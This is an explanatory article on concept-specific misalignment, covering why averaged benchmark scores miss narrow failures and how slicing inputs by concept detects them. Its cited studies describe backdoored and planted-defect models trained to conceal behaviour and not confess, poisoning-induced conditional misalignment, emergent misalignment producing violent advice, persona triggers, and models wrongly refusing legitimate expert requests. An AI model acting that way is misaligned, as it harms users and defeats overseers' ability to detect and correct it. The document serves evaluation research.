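# Concept-specific misalignment that aggregate benchmarks miss

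## Average scores, concepts and slices

An AI language model has concept-specific misalignment when it behaves as its developers want on almost every input but misbehaves far more often when the input involves one narrow subject, group, context or kind of user. Developers, customers and regulators largely compare models by scores averaged over many test questions, and a narrow failure barely changes the average. Research on the problem comes from fields that developed separately: the statistics of AI evaluation, fairness research, security testing, and interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it works.

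### How developers train a language model

A language model is a neural network, a large web of simple processing units joined by connections of adjustable strength, that takes in text and produces text. Nobody programs its answers one by one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 100 independent experts wrote for policymakers, divides the work of developing one into stages. During pre-training, the network learns to predict what comes next in an enormous collection of text, as an algorithm adjusts its connections to reduce its mistakes. After weeks or months, the result is a base model with broad knowledge but no settled way of responding to users.

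Developers then fine-tune the model, training it further on a smaller, more carefully chosen dataset. In supervised fine-tuning, the data are examples of the output they want. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own outputs, and the training process rewards the desirable ones and penalises the rest. The reward may reflect people's preferences or, for mathematics and code, an automatic check of the answer. Developers typically alternate between fine-tuning and testing until the results show that the model meets their specification. A failure that doesn't affect the test results gives them no reason to resume training.

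### From items to an aggregate score

Many of these tests are benchmarks. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 of them in *Measuring what Matters* and treat a benchmark as a task and a metric that together represent some phenomenon of interest. In GSM8K, a widely used example, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to answer grade-school math word problems, and the metric is whether the model's answer exactly matches the reference answer. Each question is one item. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) observes that researchers tend to treat the result as the ability itself, so a model that scores high on mathematics problems gets credit for mathematical reasoning in general.

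Suppose that a benchmark has n items and that the model scores s₁ on the first, s₂ on the second, and so on, with 1 for a good answer and 0 for a bad one. The aggregate score is the plain average:

S = (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ) / n

Evaluators often report a model's average score alone, according to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in its *New Report* of February 2026. NIST distinguishes using this score to measure performance on a fixed set of items from using it to estimate performance on the larger population of similar questions. The score also depends partly on chance, because a model may answer the same question differently on a second run. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, therefore recommends that evaluators report a standard error beside the mean. This is good practice, but a standard error only measures how far the average might be off and doesn't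 show which items the model failed.

To see where the failures sit, sort the items into groups so that every item falls into exactly one. If group j has mⱼ items and the model averages Sⱼ on them, the scores in that group add up to mⱼ × Sⱼ. Adding up all k groups and dividing by n gives the same aggregate score in another form:

S = w₁S₁ + w₂S₂ + … + wₖSₖ, where wⱼ = mⱼ / n

An aggregate score is the sum of each group's score multiplied by that group's share of the items. *The Flaw of Averages* (Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi, 2025) uses this weighted mean and gives the example of a biology benchmark that covers microbiology, animal biology and plant biology. If most of the questions come from one branch and the model does well only on that branch, the aggregate score overstates the model's competence in biology as a whole.

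The weights depend on how many items the benchmark has on each subject, not on how often people raise the subject in real use or how much harm an error there would do. Bean and colleagues found that 27.0% of benchmarks relied at least partly on data that happened to be easy to get, and only 17.1% drew any items at random from a defined space of tasks. A subject's share of the items may therefore bear little relation to its share of real conversations.

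When only one concept is at issue, two groups are enough: the items that involve it and the items that do not. With w for the concept's share, a for the model's result inside and b for its result outside, the formula becomes

S = w × a + (1 − w) × b

If the score on items that contain a concept falls while the score on all other items stays the same, the aggregate score falls by that drop multiplied by the share of items that contain the concept. For a concept present in one item out of a hundred, the aggregate falls by at most one percentage point.

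### Concepts and slices

In this field, a concept is a subject, group, context or kind of user that people can recognise. A slice is the set of inputs that involve a given concept.

For the topic of AI regulation, the slice includes a question about whether governments should license AI developers, a request to summarise a bill, and a student's draft essay on technology policy. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained some models to oppose AI regulation, and they class this among the behaviours that may surface only in specific contexts. A tester who asked such a model only for recipes and Python code could continue for a long time without noticing the opposition.

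A slice can be defined by a kind of user, such as cybersecurity professionals. It then consists of everything they ask, including questions that have nothing to do with security. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (Bao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes such an expert asking for code that analyses vulnerabilities. The model may refuse a legitimate request, or it may comply unsafely without asking whether the expert has authorisation. The user's profession may appear in an earlier message, in the standing instructions that a company gives the model, or nowhere at all. A benchmark of isolated questions with no information about who is asking has no items in this slice. The slice's weight w is then zero, so the model's behaviour toward these users, however bad, cannot change the score. Bao and colleagues make the related complaint that benchmarks average over people, contexts and turns of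 conversation as well as over subjects.

Slices can overlap, since one prompt can both concern AI regulation and come from a security professional. The two-group formula still holds for each concept separately, but the shares of overlapping slices do not add up to one. *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wald and colleagues, 2025) uses the narrower term "error slices" for subsets of data on which a model makes systematic errors. For example, a model might misjudge the toxicity of comments about a certain demographic group. A slice in the general sense also contains inputs that the model handles well. An evaluator needs to count these too to calculate a failure rate.

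### Misalignment and inability

A model is misaligned when it does something its developers or users do not want, even though it could do better. A model that gives a wrong drug dose because its training data contained little pharmacology lacks the ability to do better. But if a model gives most people the right dose and answers evasively to anyone who mentions being homeless, it is misaligned, since it can evidently produce the right answer.

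Researchers define misalignment somewhat differently. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) describes one common sense of the term as deviation from a specified target, such as a developer's intentions, and notes that recent working definitions include unauthorised or unintended behaviour whether or not it causes harm. It also argues for fixing the target in advance, because otherwise any bad outcome could be called misalignment after the fact and the term would have no explanatory value. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) counts behaviour as misaligned only if it causes harm and the harm arises from something in the model or its training that the designers would not endorse. Under that definition, a model that jokes about death to a user at a funeral has made a mistake, rather than shown misalignment, if nobody told it about the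 funeral. The broader definition is more useful for finding narrow failures, because an evaluator can observe unwanted behaviour long before anyone can trace its harm or its cause.

How consistently a model fails is a clue to whether it is misaligned or lacks ability. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) splits a model's error into bias, the consistent pursuit of a wrong goal, and variance, the randomness in its behavior. A failure that returns whenever one concept appears looks more like bias. But a model can also fail consistently because it lacks knowledge, or because the concept tends to occur in hard questions. A better check is to remove the concept while keeping the task and its difficulty the same. If the model then succeeds, inability is a much weaker explanation.

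An item scores zero whether the model was unable to answer well or was able to but did not, so the average is calculated the same way in both cases. Methods built to find gaps in ability can therefore also find misbehaviour. In *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks*, Bohacek, Scherrer and colleagues (2026) ran one procedure over tests of mathematics, factual accuracy, reasoning and social bias. The worst concepts for Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, included palindromes and cooking times, which look like plain inability, and the polite refusal of inappropriate requests, which is closer to alignment.

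### Tools for grouping inputs and grading replies

An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a piece of text as a point in a space with many dimensions. The model that computes it places texts with similar meaning or use close together. *BehaviorBox* (Tjuatja and Neubig, 2025), for example, uses 768 numbers for each word in its context. An evaluator can run a clustering algorithm to group neighbouring points, then look for a group with unusually many failures. The algorithm doesn't name the groups, and some have no recognisable theme, so someone has to read each group's members and work out what, if anything, they share.

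A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that splits a model's internal activity into separate features. As the model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers, its activations, in which many ideas overlap. The autoencoder's encoder computes f(x) = σ(Wx + b), where x is the list of activations, W and b are numbers that it learns, and σ turns negative values into zero. Its decoder then rebuilds x from f(x) as accurately as it can. The output f(x) has far more entries than x, but training forces nearly all of them to be zero for any given input, so single entries, the features, tend to match recognisable ideas. Another language model can then write a label for each feature. Bohacek and colleagues used a dictionary of more than 45,000 features for Llama 3.1 8B, including one labelled "English Premier League football discussions, especially about Manchester teams". They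 preferred these features to embeddings because embeddings come from outside the model under test and are harder to interpret. They accepted that the method therefore cannot detect a concept that the model does not represent internally.

Red-teaming is a deliberate search for inputs that make a model misbehave. NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, describes it as adversarial probing to identify vulnerabilities. Testers write prompts themselves or have another model write them in bulk, and they can follow up on an odd reply, which they couldn't do with a fixed list of items. Przybocki, a NIST official, argues in GovCIO Media's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated* that red-teaming and field tests with human users can help reveal effects nobody knew of beforehand. Because testers choose what to try, a successful attempt shows that a failure exists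 but not how common it is.

Open-ended replies rarely have a single reference answer, so evaluators often use an AI judge, a language model that grades replies against written criteria. In the review by Bean and colleagues, 17.1% of benchmarks used one at least in part, compared with 81.3% for exact match. Sheshadri and colleagues had a judge rate from 0 to 10 how clearly a reply showed a particular behaviour, and counted a rating of 5 or more as a case of it. Judges make it practical to grade the large numbers of replies that narrow slices require. But someone still has to write the criteria, and a judge that shares the tested model's bias on a subject may approve the replies the evaluation is meant to catch.

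A planted-defect model is one that researchers have trained to have a known hidden behaviour, so that they can test auditors on it. If an auditor finds nothing wrong with an ordinary model, the auditor may have missed a defect or there may be none, but researchers know that a planted defect is there. Sheshadri and colleagues released 56 such models with 14 behaviours among them. In one of their two recipes, they fine-tuned a model on 3,000 conversations that display the behaviour and 3,000 generic ones that keep the model normal on most inputs. They then trained the models not to confess. How hard the defects were to find depended on the recipe, so the results may not apply to defects that arise by accident.

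### Finding the concept without knowing the defect

Once an evaluator suspects a particular concept, testing it is fairly simple. They write a few hundred prompts that involve the concept and a matching set that do not, grade the replies, and compare the two failure rates. Choosing the concept is harder. About four in five of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed report scores for some subsets of their items, for instance by difficulty, but these breakdowns can only use labels that the items already have. Tjuatja and Neubig point out that it is often difficult to know beforehand which groups of data matter for a model's performance, and that established frameworks for stress-testing language systems require the tester to supply the hypothesis.

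Any method for finding the concept without already knowing the defect has to start from a candidate class, the set of concepts its search can consider. For a benchmark with topic labels, that may be a few dozen subjects. For a sparse autoencoder, it is the dictionary of features. For a red team, it is whatever concepts the testers think of or their prompt-writing models generate. The search cannot find a concept outside the class, however many prompts the evaluator runs. A larger class includes more of the concepts that might matter, but the search will also turn up more patterns that arise by chance.

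## What counts as a concept-specific failure

To search a candidate class, an evaluator needs a rule for deciding when a model's behaviour on a concept counts as a defect. Such a rule can build on research into slice discovery, the automatic grouping of a model's errors. *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) defines a model as degraded on a slice if its expected score is lower inside the slice than outside by more than a set amount. For its own classifiers of photographs, chest X-rays and brain recordings, the paper sets that amount at ten percentage points of accuracy. A definition of misbehaviour can keep this comparison and add a limit on the slice's size and a condition on what its members share.

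### The definition

Let p be the share of inputs inside a slice on which the model misbehaves, q the share outside it, and w the slice's share of all inputs. Misbehaviour means a reply that breaks a standard the evaluator wrote down before looking at the results. The model has a concept-specific failure if:

1. p − q is greater than a margin m, which the evaluator states in advance;
2. w is below a small limit, such as 1%;
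3. people can tell from an input and its context, without seeing the model's reply, whether it involves the concept.

Suppose the margin is ten points, the size limit is 1%, and one question in 500 is about organ donation. A model that evades 40% of the organ donation questions and 2% of all other questions has a concept-specific failure. If it evaded 37% of the other questions, it would be evasive in general, and the three-point difference would be smaller than the margin.

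The size of the margin should depend on the harm. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on recipes, a fifth of which were for fish dishes with a deliberately poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to ordinary test questions. But when the researchers changed a remark about being bored on a road trip to one about a fishing trip, 8.7% of the answers were misaligned. This model would pass with a margin of ten points, but few developers would want to release it.

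Other ways of setting the margin have their own drawbacks. Gannamaneni, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions*, mostly use a ratio, with a cut-off at 1.5 times the overall error rate. A ratio catches the fishing trip, but it also catches a rise from one bad reply in 10,000 to two. Chung, Kraska and colleagues (2018), in *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation*, divide the difference by the spread of individual results to get an effect size:

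φ = √2 × (L₁ − L₂) / √(σ₁² + σ₂²)

Here L₁ and L₂ are the average losses inside and outside the slice, and σ₁ and σ₂ are the standard deviations. For replies scored as pass or fail, φ is 0.44 when the failure rates are 8.7% and zero, but only 0.20 when they are 50% and 40%. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. Effect size therefore gives more weight to a failure that is absent outside the slice, but it still does not measure how bad each reply is. For advice that could poison someone, even a margin of one point may be too lenient.

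The size limit excludes failures broad enough to show up in an average. Chung and colleagues prefer large slices because they want repairs that noticeably improve the model as a whole. Size depends on the collection of inputs. Fishing may account for well under 1% of a general chatbot's conversations but nearly all of those held by an assistant sold to trawler crews, so the evaluator has to say which collection w refers to.

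Some researchers compare a slice with the whole collection instead of with the remainder. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) do this in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, using a threshold of 20 points. The choice makes little difference for small slices. If r is the overall failure rate, p − r equals (1 − w)(p − q), which is 99% of p − q when w is 1%.

It matters more that p covers the whole slice. An algorithm might collect twenty photographs of snowy stop signs that a driving system missed, but if the system detects most other stop signs in snow, it has no particular weakness there. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (2024) warns that automatically discovered groups often fail to reflect a real weakness in this way. Johnson and colleagues tested this by asking 15 computer science students to describe groups of photographs on which an object detector did badly, then measuring the detector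 on a separate sample that matched each description. Of the descriptions that fitted at least 15 of the 20 photographs shown, only 60% identified a real weakness, compared with 61% of all descriptions of algorithm-made groups.

Chung and colleagues also include statistical significance in their definition of a problematic slice. Significance is better treated as evidence of a failure, since a failure can exist before anyone has collected enough replies to establish it.

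### Why the definition limits which groups count

Without the third condition, almost every imperfect model would have a concept-specific failure. The set of all inputs on which a model misbehaves has a failure rate of 100%, and the rate outside it is zero, so the gap exceeds any margin. If the model misbehaves on 0.5% of inputs, the set also falls within a size limit of 1%, and improving the model only shrinks the set. Any group of these errors also has a failure rate of 100%, and 100 errors can form 2¹⁰⁰ − 1 groups.

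Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2018) point out in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* that nobody can insist on fair treatment for every conceivable subgroup, because any imperfect classifier would then be unfair to the group of people it misclassified. Gannamaneni and colleagues similarly point out that, in slice discovery, a slice containing all the errors meets the requirement for a high error rate, but the evaluator learns nothing new from it.

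Real algorithms can come close to this. Gannamaneni and colleagues ran Eyuboglu and colleagues' Domino method on about 200,000 photographs of celebrities. An image classifier had correctly labelled 94.44% of them as showing a person. Domino's top group contained 11,726 photographs. The classifier had mislabelled 62% of these, which accounted for 64% of all its errors. Gannamaneni and colleagues looked through a sample and found it hard to say what set the group apart.

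The third condition rules out looking at the model's reply to decide whether a prompt fits the description. This excludes "inputs this model gets wrong", which is understandable but doesn't let an evaluator predict which new prompts the model will fail on. An evaluator can recognize "questions about fishing" before the model answers, and can then test whether the model fails on them as predicted.

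Still, the argument proves only that something must limit the groups before the results are in, and that limit need not involve human understanding. Kearns and colleagues use a mathematical limit. They consider only a class of groups simple enough that a large sample gives reliable estimates for all of them at once. In one experiment, the class contained every group that a weighted sum of 18 attributes can pick out, most of which would have no name. The reasons for requiring a recognisable concept are practical. If evaluators and developers cannot describe a group, evaluators cannot easily write new prompts for it, and developers cannot judge whether there is a good reason for the model to treat it differently.

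### Recognisable to whom

People often disagree about what a group of examples has in common. Johnson and colleagues showed each of 40 algorithm-made groups of photographs to three people. All three gave equivalent descriptions for only 25% of the groups, including one they all described as broccoli on pizza. For 30% of the groups, all three descriptions differed.

This is a serious problem for anyone who has to name a group by looking at it, but the definition requires only the easier task of sorting inputs once somebody has named the concept. People who would never have thought of "broccoli on pizza" can still say whether a photograph shows it. An evaluator can check whether a concept meets this requirement by having two people sort the same prompts using the same written description. If they often disagree, the description is too vague or the concept does not qualify.

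The people who do the sorting may need to be specialists. Eyuboglu and colleagues describe models that detect collapsed lungs on X-rays partly by looking for a chest drain, a tube that doctors insert as treatment. These models often make mistakes on patients without a drain. Recognising that slice on an X-ray usually takes a physician, so a claim about a concept should state who can recognise it. Yu, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness*, calculate coherence from the geometry of the data instead of relying on human observers. Their measure can help people choose which groups to inspect, but a compact group may still have no theme that anyone can describe.

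A model may also group inputs by features for which people have no word. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) assume that machines and people form different concepts, and expect the gap to widen as machines surpass human performance. Their example is the 37th move the Go program AlphaGo made in its second game against Lee Sedol in 2016. The move surprised experts, and they say nobody has yet worked out the general idea behind it. Hewitt and colleagues propose inventing new words for such concepts.

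There is some evidence that language models pick up patterns that readers cannot see. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* reports that a model could become misaligned after training on sequences of numbers generated by a version of GPT-4.1 that researchers had made misaligned. This happened even though the researchers had removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666 and 911. It is unclear how general the effect is, because *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes it to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on to the network. The experiment also concerns training data, so it is only indirect evidence that a user's prompt could set off misbehaviour in the same way.

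People can sometimes learn a concept they have no word for. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) extracted concepts from the chess program AlphaZero that were missing from human games, and turned them into puzzles for four top grandmasters. After studying AlphaZero's solutions, all four got better at finding its moves. Schut and colleagues count something as a concept if it can be taught to another player or program and then helps with a task. Similarly, for the third condition, a concept could count as recognisable if people can learn from examples to sort new inputs correctly. However, world-class players were the most likely people to succeed, and ordinary evaluators may do worse with a language model's concepts.

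Some groups would fail even this test. *The Theory of Artificial Immutability* (Wachter, 2022) describes groups that algorithms form from mouse movements, web traffic or individual pixels, and that feed into decisions about loans and jobs. Their members can lose out without learning that the group exists, and Wachter argues that anti-discrimination law should protect them, which it generally does not. The definition would not cover a language model that treated such a group badly, which is a real drawback. An evaluator who finds a pattern that cannot be named but holds up on fresh inputs should still report it, but will have to study it statistically, since nobody can write new prompts for a group they cannot describe.

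### How it differs from related problems

A model that misbehaves in one reply out of a thousand, whatever the subject, makes rare, random errors. A few of these will involve the same subject by chance. Testing the model on new prompts about that subject can show whether there is a pattern. If there is none, the failure rate will drop back to about one in a thousand. *CB-SLICE* (2026) uses a quicker filter for image classifiers. It ranks groups of errors higher if their members have similar content and receive consistent wrong labels, because other groups may be noise.

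In emergent misalignment, narrow training causes broad misbehaviour. In the best-known example, GPT-4o was fine-tuned only on insecure code, and it then told users to electrocute themselves and called for the eradication of humanity. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) defines emergent misalignment as an increase in misaligned behaviour that fine-tuning causes, on prompts and with content outside the training subject, and that does not come from a loss of ability. A concept-specific failure, by contrast, is misbehaviour confined to a narrow set of inputs, whatever its cause.

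*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) describes emergent misalignment as broad but uneven across test questions. Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight models on 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy. Models with nearly the same overall rate of misbehaviour could differ greatly in which kinds they showed. However, an evaluator who sorts replies by kind of misbehaviour could still miss that most of the bad replies concern one subject.

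The poisoned-recipe model belongs to both categories. Training only on harmful data can make a model misbehave everywhere, but mixing in harmless recipes left the misbehaviour visible only on prompts about fish or the sea. If the margin is set at a few points, that counts as a concept-specific failure. On those prompts, however, the misbehaviour extended well beyond recipes. When Dubiński and colleagues asked how to make a quick buck in the maritime industry, 4.3% of the answers were misaligned. The definition still applies because it restricts only the inputs, and a model can misbehave on them in any number of ways.

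A backdoor is a hidden behaviour, usually planted, that a trigger switches on. If the trigger is a fixed phrase, rewording the prompt stops the behaviour, whereas a concept-specific failure should persist under paraphrase. Concept-specific failures can be deliberate, so a defect that researchers plant on an entire subject, as in some *AuditBench* models, counts.

Some triggers fall between a phrase and a concept. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on data that included answers in the persona of Hitler, always under the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". The models later gave their name as Hitler almost every time they received that instruction. Some models also did so when told to be funny while roleplaying, or never to adopt unexpected characters. Since even the opposite instruction could trigger the persona, the trigger seems to depend more on wording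 than on meaning, and so to be closer to a loose phrase than a concept.

A jailbreak is a prompt crafted to get past a model's safeguards. The same trick may work on many subjects, and the user normally uses it deliberately. A concept-specific failure also affects people who ask plain questions in good faith. If a trick works on only one subject, an evaluator can test whether the model also fails on ordinary prompts about that subject.

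Distribution shift, a difference between the inputs a model receives in training and in use, can cause a concept-specific failure, but such failures can also occur without it. Eyuboglu and colleagues assumed that their training and test data came from the same distribution, and still built hundreds of cases in which a model did badly on a slice. In some, the slice was rare in the training data. In others, the training labels were less accurate inside the slice, or the model had learned to rely on a misleading cue such as the chest drain.

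### Hard cases

A model that refuses every request for help with building a weapon, as its developer intended, does not have a concept-specific failure. Its refusal rate is far higher on these requests than on others, and anyone can recognise the subject, but the refusals meet the standard. The same model would have a failure if it also refused to explain the Battle of Agincourt. The way an evaluator counts refusals can greatly change the measured failure rate. Suppose a model refuses 60 prompts out of 100 and answers 10 of the others badly. Its failure rate is 10% if refusals count as good replies, 25% if the evaluator leaves them out, and 70% if they count as failures. Domingues and colleagues count refusals as good replies for dangerous content and leave them out for deception and hallucination.

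The concept can also be unrelated to the task. Suppose a user asks for a payroll program and mentions that the office is in a politically contested region. The program runs but stores passwords insecurely, a mistake the model doesn't make for offices elsewhere. Researchers have reported a similar pattern in code from the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1. This counts as a concept-specific failure because the prompt involves the region, even if only in passing. But a judge that checks the reply for political bias would find nothing wrong, and a benchmark that files the prompt under "coding" wouldn't group it with other prompts about the region.

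Models may also change their replies according to who is asking, and often they should. A ten-year-old needs a simpler explanation of vaccines than a nurse does, and the child's version would be a bad reply to the nurse. The evaluator therefore has to compare how often each kind of user gets a reply that is bad by the standard appropriate to them. The third condition may also be hard to meet if the model guesses a user's background from spelling or rhythm, because people reading the same prompt may be unable to tell who belongs to the slice. Prompts that state the background avoid this problem, but the model may react differently to an explicit statement than to a subtle cue.

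Some failures appear only when two concepts are combined. Kearns and colleagues imagine a classifier that approves exactly the black men and the white women in a population where race and gender are independent and evenly split. Half of each race and half of each gender are approved, so checking race or gender alone shows no disparity, yet no black woman is approved. The definition can accommodate this by treating "black women" as one concept. Because longer combinations are harder to recognise, Chung and colleagues drop any slice if a description with fewer conditions already qualifies. This can hide a worse failure. In the celebrity photographs, the classifier missed 44% of hat wearers who were not bald but 69% of women in hats. Hats alone would qualify, so the rule would leave out women in hats. An evaluator can avoid this by comparing each combination with the broader groups that contain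 it and reporting it separately if the gap again exceeds the margin.

People may disagree about what counts as misbehaviour on a disputed political subject. Suppose a model answers every question about abortion by setting out both sides. One reader considers this fair, while another thinks it evades a moral question that has a right answer. The failure rate might be 3% by the first reader's standard and 90% by the second's. Bao and colleagues object to settling such disagreements by majority vote, because the resulting label hides minority views. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) goes further and argues that nobody can measure degrees of misalignment for complex objectives, even in principle. That seems too strong for a comparison between two slices. Once evaluators have stated a standard, they can count the replies that break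 it and report the results alongside those under rival standards. People who disagree about the subject can also accept some of the same standards. If a model writes a persuasive essay for one side but refuses to write one for the other, both sides can agree that it treated them unequally.

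## Why an average score hides the failure, and what a breakdown by concept shows

Suppose a benchmark has 10,000 items, ten of which (0.1%) concern hospice care. A model with a severe failure specific to that concept might fail 52% of the time on those ten items, perhaps by giving evasive answers about pain relief, and 2% of the time on the rest.

### How far the average moves

With these numbers, the overall failure rate is

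0.001 × 52% + 0.999 × 2% = 2.05%

Without the defect it would be 2%. The defect moves the average by 0.05 percentage points, or about five extra failures in 10,000 items.

Ordinary sampling error is larger than that. For items scored as pass or fail, *Adding Error Bars to Evals* gives the standard error of a rate r measured on n items as √(r(1 − r) / n). Here that is

√(0.02 × 0.98 / 10,000) = 0.0014, or 0.14 points

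The shift is only about a third of a standard error. If evaluators tested a model with no defect on many benchmarks of this size, its measured failure rate would be off by at least 0.05 points about seven times in ten.

Researchers commonly want a difference of about two standard errors before they take it seriously. To find how many items that would take here, set 2 × √(0.0196 / n) equal to 0.0005:

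n = 4 × 0.0196 / 0.0005² ≈ 310,000

Even this figure is optimistic, because it assumes the evaluator knows that a model without the defect would fail exactly 2% of the time. Measured rates also scatter on both sides of the true rate, so a benchmark of this size would show a shift of two standard errors only about half the time. Raising that to 80% takes about 615,000 items.

Better statistics can reduce the number of items needed. If an earlier version of the model lacked the defect, the evaluator can give both versions the same items and look only at those where the results differ. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) uses √(d / n) as the standard error for such a paired comparison, where n is the number of items and d is the share on which the two models disagree. If d is 1%, the requirement falls to 160,000 items. Asking each question several times and averaging the results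 also helps. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) finds that randomness in a model's answers typically adds more noise than the choice of questions, and that removing this randomness can allow evaluators to detect differences several times smaller. A standard error one third as large would reduce the requirement from 310,000 items to about 35,000.

These savings require an earlier version without the defect, and even then no one could tell from a significant shift in the average that hospice care was the cause. The real standard errors may also be larger than reported. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that typical evaluation software reports standard errors 40 to 60% too small.

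### What ten prompts can do

An evaluator who already suspects hospice care can test the model on ten prompts about it and report a defect if it fails three or more. If each prompt fails independently with probability p, the chance of exactly k failures is

C(10, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)¹⁰⁻ᵏ

where C(10, k) is the number of ways to choose k prompts out of ten. The results for a model without the defect and a model with it are:

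| Failures out of ten | Without the defect (p = 2%) | With the defect (p = 52%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 81.71% | 0.06% |
| 1 | 16.67% | 0.70% |
| 2 | 1.53% | 3.43% |
| 3 or more | 0.09% | 95.80% |

The rule catches the defect about 96% of the time and gives a false alarm less than 0.1% of the time. In this example the evaluator doesn't have to write the prompts, because the benchmark already contains ten, but the average mixes their results with 9,990 others. If hospice care were half as common, detecting the defect from the average would take four times as many items, while the direct test would still take ten prompts.

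The calculation assumes that the prompts are independent, but ten rewordings of one question are not. In the extreme case, all ten succeed or fail together, which amounts to asking one question. The rule then catches the defect only 52% of the time and gives a false alarm 2% of the time. Real benchmarks have a milder form of this problem. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* found that the standard error on DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, tripled after accounting for this grouping. The ten prompts should therefore cover different situations, such as a nurse's question about morphine, a letter to an insurer and a summary of a leaflet for families.

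Ten prompts are also too few to measure a failure rate. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, show that the usual error bars, which rely on the bell curve, are much too narrow for small tests. If the model passes all ten prompts, the usual formula gives a standard error of zero, which implies certainty that the model never fails. Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one. With no failures in ten prompts, the 95% Wilson interval for the failure rate runs from zero to 28%.

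If the model failed only 10% of the hospice prompts, the rule would catch the defect just 7% of the time. With 100 prompts and a threshold of eight failures, the chance rises to 79%, and the false alarm rate stays below 0.1%. This is still thousands of times fewer prompts than the average would need, but the evaluator must think to test hospice care. Testing 45,000 concepts, roughly the number in the Llama dictionary, with ten prompts each would take 450,000 prompts and produce about 39 false alarms.

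OpenAI has tested and improved ChatGPT on a real slice of messages that was even smaller. Its *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes work with more than 170 mental health experts on how the chatbot answers people in distress. OpenAI estimates that 0.01% of messages show signs of conditions such as psychosis or mania, according to heise online's *ChatGPT*. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* reports that the share of replies that followed OpenAI's rules rose from 27% to 92% in tests on psychosis-related prompts. If those rates held for real messages, the change would have lowered the overall failure rate by less than 0.01 percentage points. OpenAI could measure the improvement because it had chosen the subject in advance.

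### Absent concepts and cancelled losses

The example assumed that the benchmark contained hospice items in proportion to their frequency in the population. A benchmark of only 1,000 items drawn at random from that population would have a 37% chance (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) of containing none, in which case the defect would not affect the score.

Most benchmarks do not draw their questions at random, and they can miss whole areas. In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) sorted 194,955 questions from six well-known benchmarks by the capabilities and tendencies listed in the code of practice for the EU's AI Act. They used a language model to do this, after checking it against human judgements. On average, 61.6% of a benchmark's relevant questions concerned the tendency to make things up, and 31.2% concerned unreliable performance. No question tested whether a model could evade human oversight,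 copy itself or develop AI on its own.

More than half of those questions came from one benchmark, MMLU, a collection of exam questions on 57 subjects, and developers may test dangerous capabilities separately, so we can infer little from the study about a model's testing as a whole. But it does show that nearly 200,000 questions may provide little information about a given risk. Benchmark designers can also remove sensitive subjects unintentionally. Bao and colleagues point out that alignment datasets often drop examples on which human raters disagree, which are often the examples where values conflict.

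An improvement elsewhere can also cancel a loss. Suppose an update introduces the hospice defect but lowers the failure rate on everything else from 2% to 1.95%. The overall rate stays at 2%, and even a benchmark of a million items would show no change. *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (2026) calls the total change in individual results "churn", as opposed to the net difference in the score.

Churn is common. Singh collected 1,707 comparisons between language models and compressed versions of them, which store their numbers less precisely to save memory. In 145 comparisons, the two versions had exactly the same accuracy, but in 128 of those, they got different items right. The median churn was about five times the median change in accuracy.

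The same pattern appears when a newer model replaces an older one. In *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, Xu and Wu (2026) asked GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each of 900 questions 50 times. They counted a newer model as reliably worse on a question if its success rate was at least 20 points lower and the drop was statistically significant. GPT-5.5 scored 7.3 points higher than GPT-5.4 on hard olympiad mathematics but was reliably worse on 6% of the problems. On instruction following, it scored 1.9 points higher but was reliably worse on 8.3% of the prompts. To check for false positives, Xu and Wu shuffled the results between the two models 1,000 times and found no reliable changes in the shuffled data.

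This is good evidence that gains can offset losses in an average score, but not that the losses share a subject. If the items that got worse have nothing in common, they are not a concept-specific failure. One of the losses did have a common theme. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 3.9 points lower than GPT-5.5 on instruction following, but nearly all of the drop disappeared when Xu and Wu used a scoring rule that ignored small differences in format. The newer model had mostly become worse at following instructions to the letter. An evaluator who saw only the average might have concluded that it understood instructions less well.

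### Competency Gaps

An obvious remedy is for evaluators to report results by concept. Even coarse labels can show large differences. Bohacek and colleagues cite an earlier breakdown of MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, in which a model that averaged 54% overall scored between 27% and 74% depending on the topic.

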